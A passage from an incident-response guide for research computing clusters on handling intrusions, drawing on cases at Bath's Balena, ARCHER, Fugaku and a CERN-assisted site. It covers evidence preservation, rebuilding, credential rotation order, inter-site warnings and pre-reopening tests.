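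If the intruder is deleting or copying data, suspending the compromised account and ending its sessions come first. Otherwise, administrators can first take a few minutes to save evidence that may show how the intruder got in. EGI asks centres to save a suspicious process's memory before killing it.

In step 5, staff should work from what the account could have read, because Linux does not normally log every file a user opens and a file's last-access date is unreliable. A recent reachability review will already show most of what the account could have read.

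In the laboratory case, the clean-up removed the miner, its files and the user account. That stopped the mining, but because no one had kept copies, the laboratory also lost evidence of when the intruder arrived and what else they had opened. Suspending the account instead of deleting it would have stopped the intruder just as well.

Someone should check the owner's laptop for malware before she gets the account back, because any malware that stole her old password will steal the new one too.

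### When an intruder may have had root

If staff find an altered SSH program, hidden processes or a root session that nobody can explain, they should treat every credential stored or used on the affected machines as exposed. This includes passwords that people typed, keys they unlocked and agents they forwarded. If the machines mount home directories over plain NFS, it also includes the keys and tokens of people who haven't logged in for a year. On a Slurm cluster, it includes the MUNGE key.

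Bath limited its password reset to people active on Balena between 3 and 15 May, when a program might have been recording passwords. Davenport had no evidence of such a program, but noted that its absence was hard to prove. The usual practice would have been to reset the passwords of all 25,000 university users, days before the first online exams. Davenport's narrower reset was reasonable for typed passwords if the intruders had not arrived before 3 May. Activity dates can't be used to identify which private keys stored on the cluster were exposed, because an intruder could read them whether or not their owners had logged in.

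#### Preserving evidence

EGI's procedure tells centres not to restart or switch off affected machines, because that erases what is in memory, including programs that never existed as files. Staff should disconnect the machine at the network switch, and unplug the cable only if there is no other way. They should snapshot virtual machines rather than destroy them. EGI also recommends recording every action with the time, so investigators can later distinguish the administrators' changes from the intruder's.

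A centre with hundreds of nodes can't copy them all for examination. It should choose the login nodes, Slurm's controller, the storage server and a few compute nodes with suspicious jobs. Staff should copy compute nodes without disks first, because a restart leaves nothing to examine. The copies will contain users' keys and research data, so staff should encrypt them.

#### Rebuilding

After a root compromise, the machines need a fresh installation from trusted media, such as the distributor's signed packages on a computer the intruder could not reach. If staff only delete the malware they have found, the intruder may still have other ways back in. Staff also need to rebuild the cluster's own installation server before using it to reinstall other machines.

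Reinstalling the compute nodes did not remove the intruders at the site CERN helped. They had first entered through a server's management controller, a small computer that lets staff control the server remotely even when its operating system is off. The controller was open to the internet and had its default password. From there the intruders reached other controllers, switches and power units, and set up their own virtual machine that would let them back in even if staff changed the controller's password. One host also held unprotected SSH keys belonging to users and administrators. Staff should therefore secure the management network first, then rebuild the servers that install and control the others, and the compute nodes last.

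Balena's administrator tried to rebuild the cluster with a newer version of its operating system but had problems with the file system, which came from a different supplier. The company that had assembled the cluster had gone into liquidation. Bath eventually reopened the cluster with the old version, fully updated. A practice rebuild of one node each year would reveal such problems before an emergency.

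### Replacing credentials in the right order

Owners should immediately revoke keys that open other institutions' systems, since this doesn't depend on the state of the cluster. They have to revoke each key on every system that accepts it, because deleting the key file from the cluster leaves the thief's copy working. They should also revoke tokens with the company that issued them. This is easier if users already have a list of where each key works.

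Staff should secure machines before replacing the cluster's own credentials, because any new key created or password typed on a compromised machine is immediately exposed. They should first give administrators clean computers, then secure the systems that issue credentials, such as the login service and any certificate authority. Next, they replace administrator keys and controller passwords. They replace host keys, the MUNGE key and service account credentials as they rebuild each machine. Users change their passwords and keys last, on their own computers.

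RIKEN replaced Fugaku's administrative keys before rebuilding the affected servers. RIKEN was right not to wait, because the intruder could have used the stolen keys in the meantime. If anyone used the new keys on a server that the intruder still controlled, RIKEN will need to replace them again.

After the 2020 intrusion, Edinburgh had to replace every password and SSH key on ARCHER, according to Infosecurity Magazine. At Bath, the staff of another cluster suggested disabling all SSH keys, and Davenport noted that this would cause users considerable trouble. A manager then approved a message to users that did not mention SSH keys. People who change their password after such a message may think they are safe while an old key still opens their account.

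### Warning other sites

A centre can't tell which outside systems its users' stolen keys will open, so it has to warn other centres before it knows much. EGI asks for a first message within four hours of discovering a suspected incident. The template example in EGI's *How to report a security incident* contains little more than the address of a malicious connection and a request that other sites check for successful logins from it. A fuller message follows, listing the affected machines, the times and time zone, other sites possibly involved and recommended actions.

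Other bodies set similar deadlines. IRIS (2021), which provides shared computing for British science, also allows four hours. Science Mesh, which links research institutions' file-sharing services, allows one working day. The *Incident Response Procedure* of GÉANT, Europe's research network organisation, requires institutions to answer one another's requests for help within one working day.

EGI's deadlines count only working hours. RIKEN confirmed the Fugaku intrusion at 16:33 on a Friday, so with a nine-to-five working day, a four-hour deadline would have passed at about 12:30 on Monday. RIKEN told its partners on Sunday morning, 42 hours after confirmation, and would have met that deadline. If the four hours had started with Thursday's suspicious traffic, the deadline would have passed on Friday. Attackers can use stolen keys at weekends, so centres that share users should also exchange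 phone numbers that someone answers out of hours.

In 2020, the warning reached ARCHER from Jülich through the German and British offices of ARCHER's manufacturer. Bath received it late in the evening with a vague subject line, and the university's mail system later classified its own team's emails about the incident as spam. Davenport complains that the group running Britain's regional clusters kept information to itself, and that universities outside the group were much worse off than Bath. A warning list should include small departmental clusters, and somebody should send a test message through it each year.

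#### Investigation and privacy

Investigators sometimes want to delay a warning so that the intruder doesn't find out, and they have some reason to worry, since the Stakkato intruder had a copy of a San Diego security officer's inbox. But if users' keys have already been stolen, a delay gives the intruder more time to use them elsewhere. A sensible compromise is to send an early warning without details of the investigation, over a channel that doesn't depend on the compromised network.

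The first message rarely needs a person's name, because most sites can search their logs with just an address and a time range. If a site has an account for an affected user, its security team also needs the username, but the centre can send that privately. EGI's template limits distribution to trusted security teams that need to know, and EGI says its team handles all reports confidentially. EGI can also put an account on an emergency suspension list. If it won't hinder the investigation, EGI asks the account's owner whether the activity was legitimate.

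Staff should revisit legal decisions as the facts change. At Bath, the security manager concluded that no data protection notice was necessary. About six hours later, the team decided that the intruders had compromised Balena.

### Before reopening

The tests below cover the separate management network that RIKEN requires before it reopens Fugaku, along with the other repairs.

| Area | Test before users return |
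|---|---|
| Machines | Each server runs a fresh installation from trusted media, and its management controller has a new password |
| Management network | Connections to it from the public web server, a login node and a compute node all fail |
| Credentials | An old administrator key, an old user key and the old MUNGE key are all useless |
| Jobs | The queue is empty or on hold until owners have checked their scripts and scheduled tasks |
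| Software environments | A maintainer has rebuilt each shared environment from a list of versions |
| Home directories | No unexplained keys or changes to startup files remain |
| Monitoring | A test login and a test sudo command appear on the separate logging machine |

Restoring files from a backup can bring back a key that the intruder added, so staff should use a backup from before the first known access and still check it. Rebuilding a Python environment is usually quicker than searching thousands of files for an altered line.

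Like Bath, a site may pass all of these tests without knowing how the intruder became root. It can still reopen if the delay would be worse than the remaining risk, but it should tell users, keep especially sensitive projects off the system, and monitor the system more closely for the first few weeks.

Operators can restore service in stages. TSUBAME4's *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026) describes how operators of a Tokyo supercomputer did this after an urgent vulnerability, with no intrusion reported. Users could first browse their files through the web portal. The login nodes came back the next morning, and the compute nodes followed gradually over the day. After an intrusion, operators could begin by letting users only retrieve their data. Users could then continue their work elsewhere, though they should not run programs from those files until someone has checked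 them.

#### The cost of staying closed

Balena had 3,000 processor cores, so it lost up to 648,000 core-hours (3,000 × 24 × 9) in its nine days offline. 凤凰网 reported Fugaku's annual operating budget as about 14 billion yen, which is 38 million yen a day, or roughly 800 million yen (5 million dollars) for the first three weeks. These figures indicate scale rather than actual losses, because an idle machine uses less electricity and some jobs can run later. They also leave out harm such as a student missing a thesis deadline.

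A centre can reduce the harm by extending project allocations and replacing lost computing time. TSUBAME4 offered compensation for interrupted jobs. Researchers can protect their work by regularly saving a long job's progress and keeping a second copy of essential data elsewhere, since a centre may have to close without warning.

Fear of downtime can also make an intrusion more likely by delaying updates. The University of Bath updated its Balena cluster only once a year, partly because jobs could run for a week and staff had to let them finish first. Balena's successor has two sets of head nodes, which run the cluster's central services, so staff can update one set while the other stays in use.
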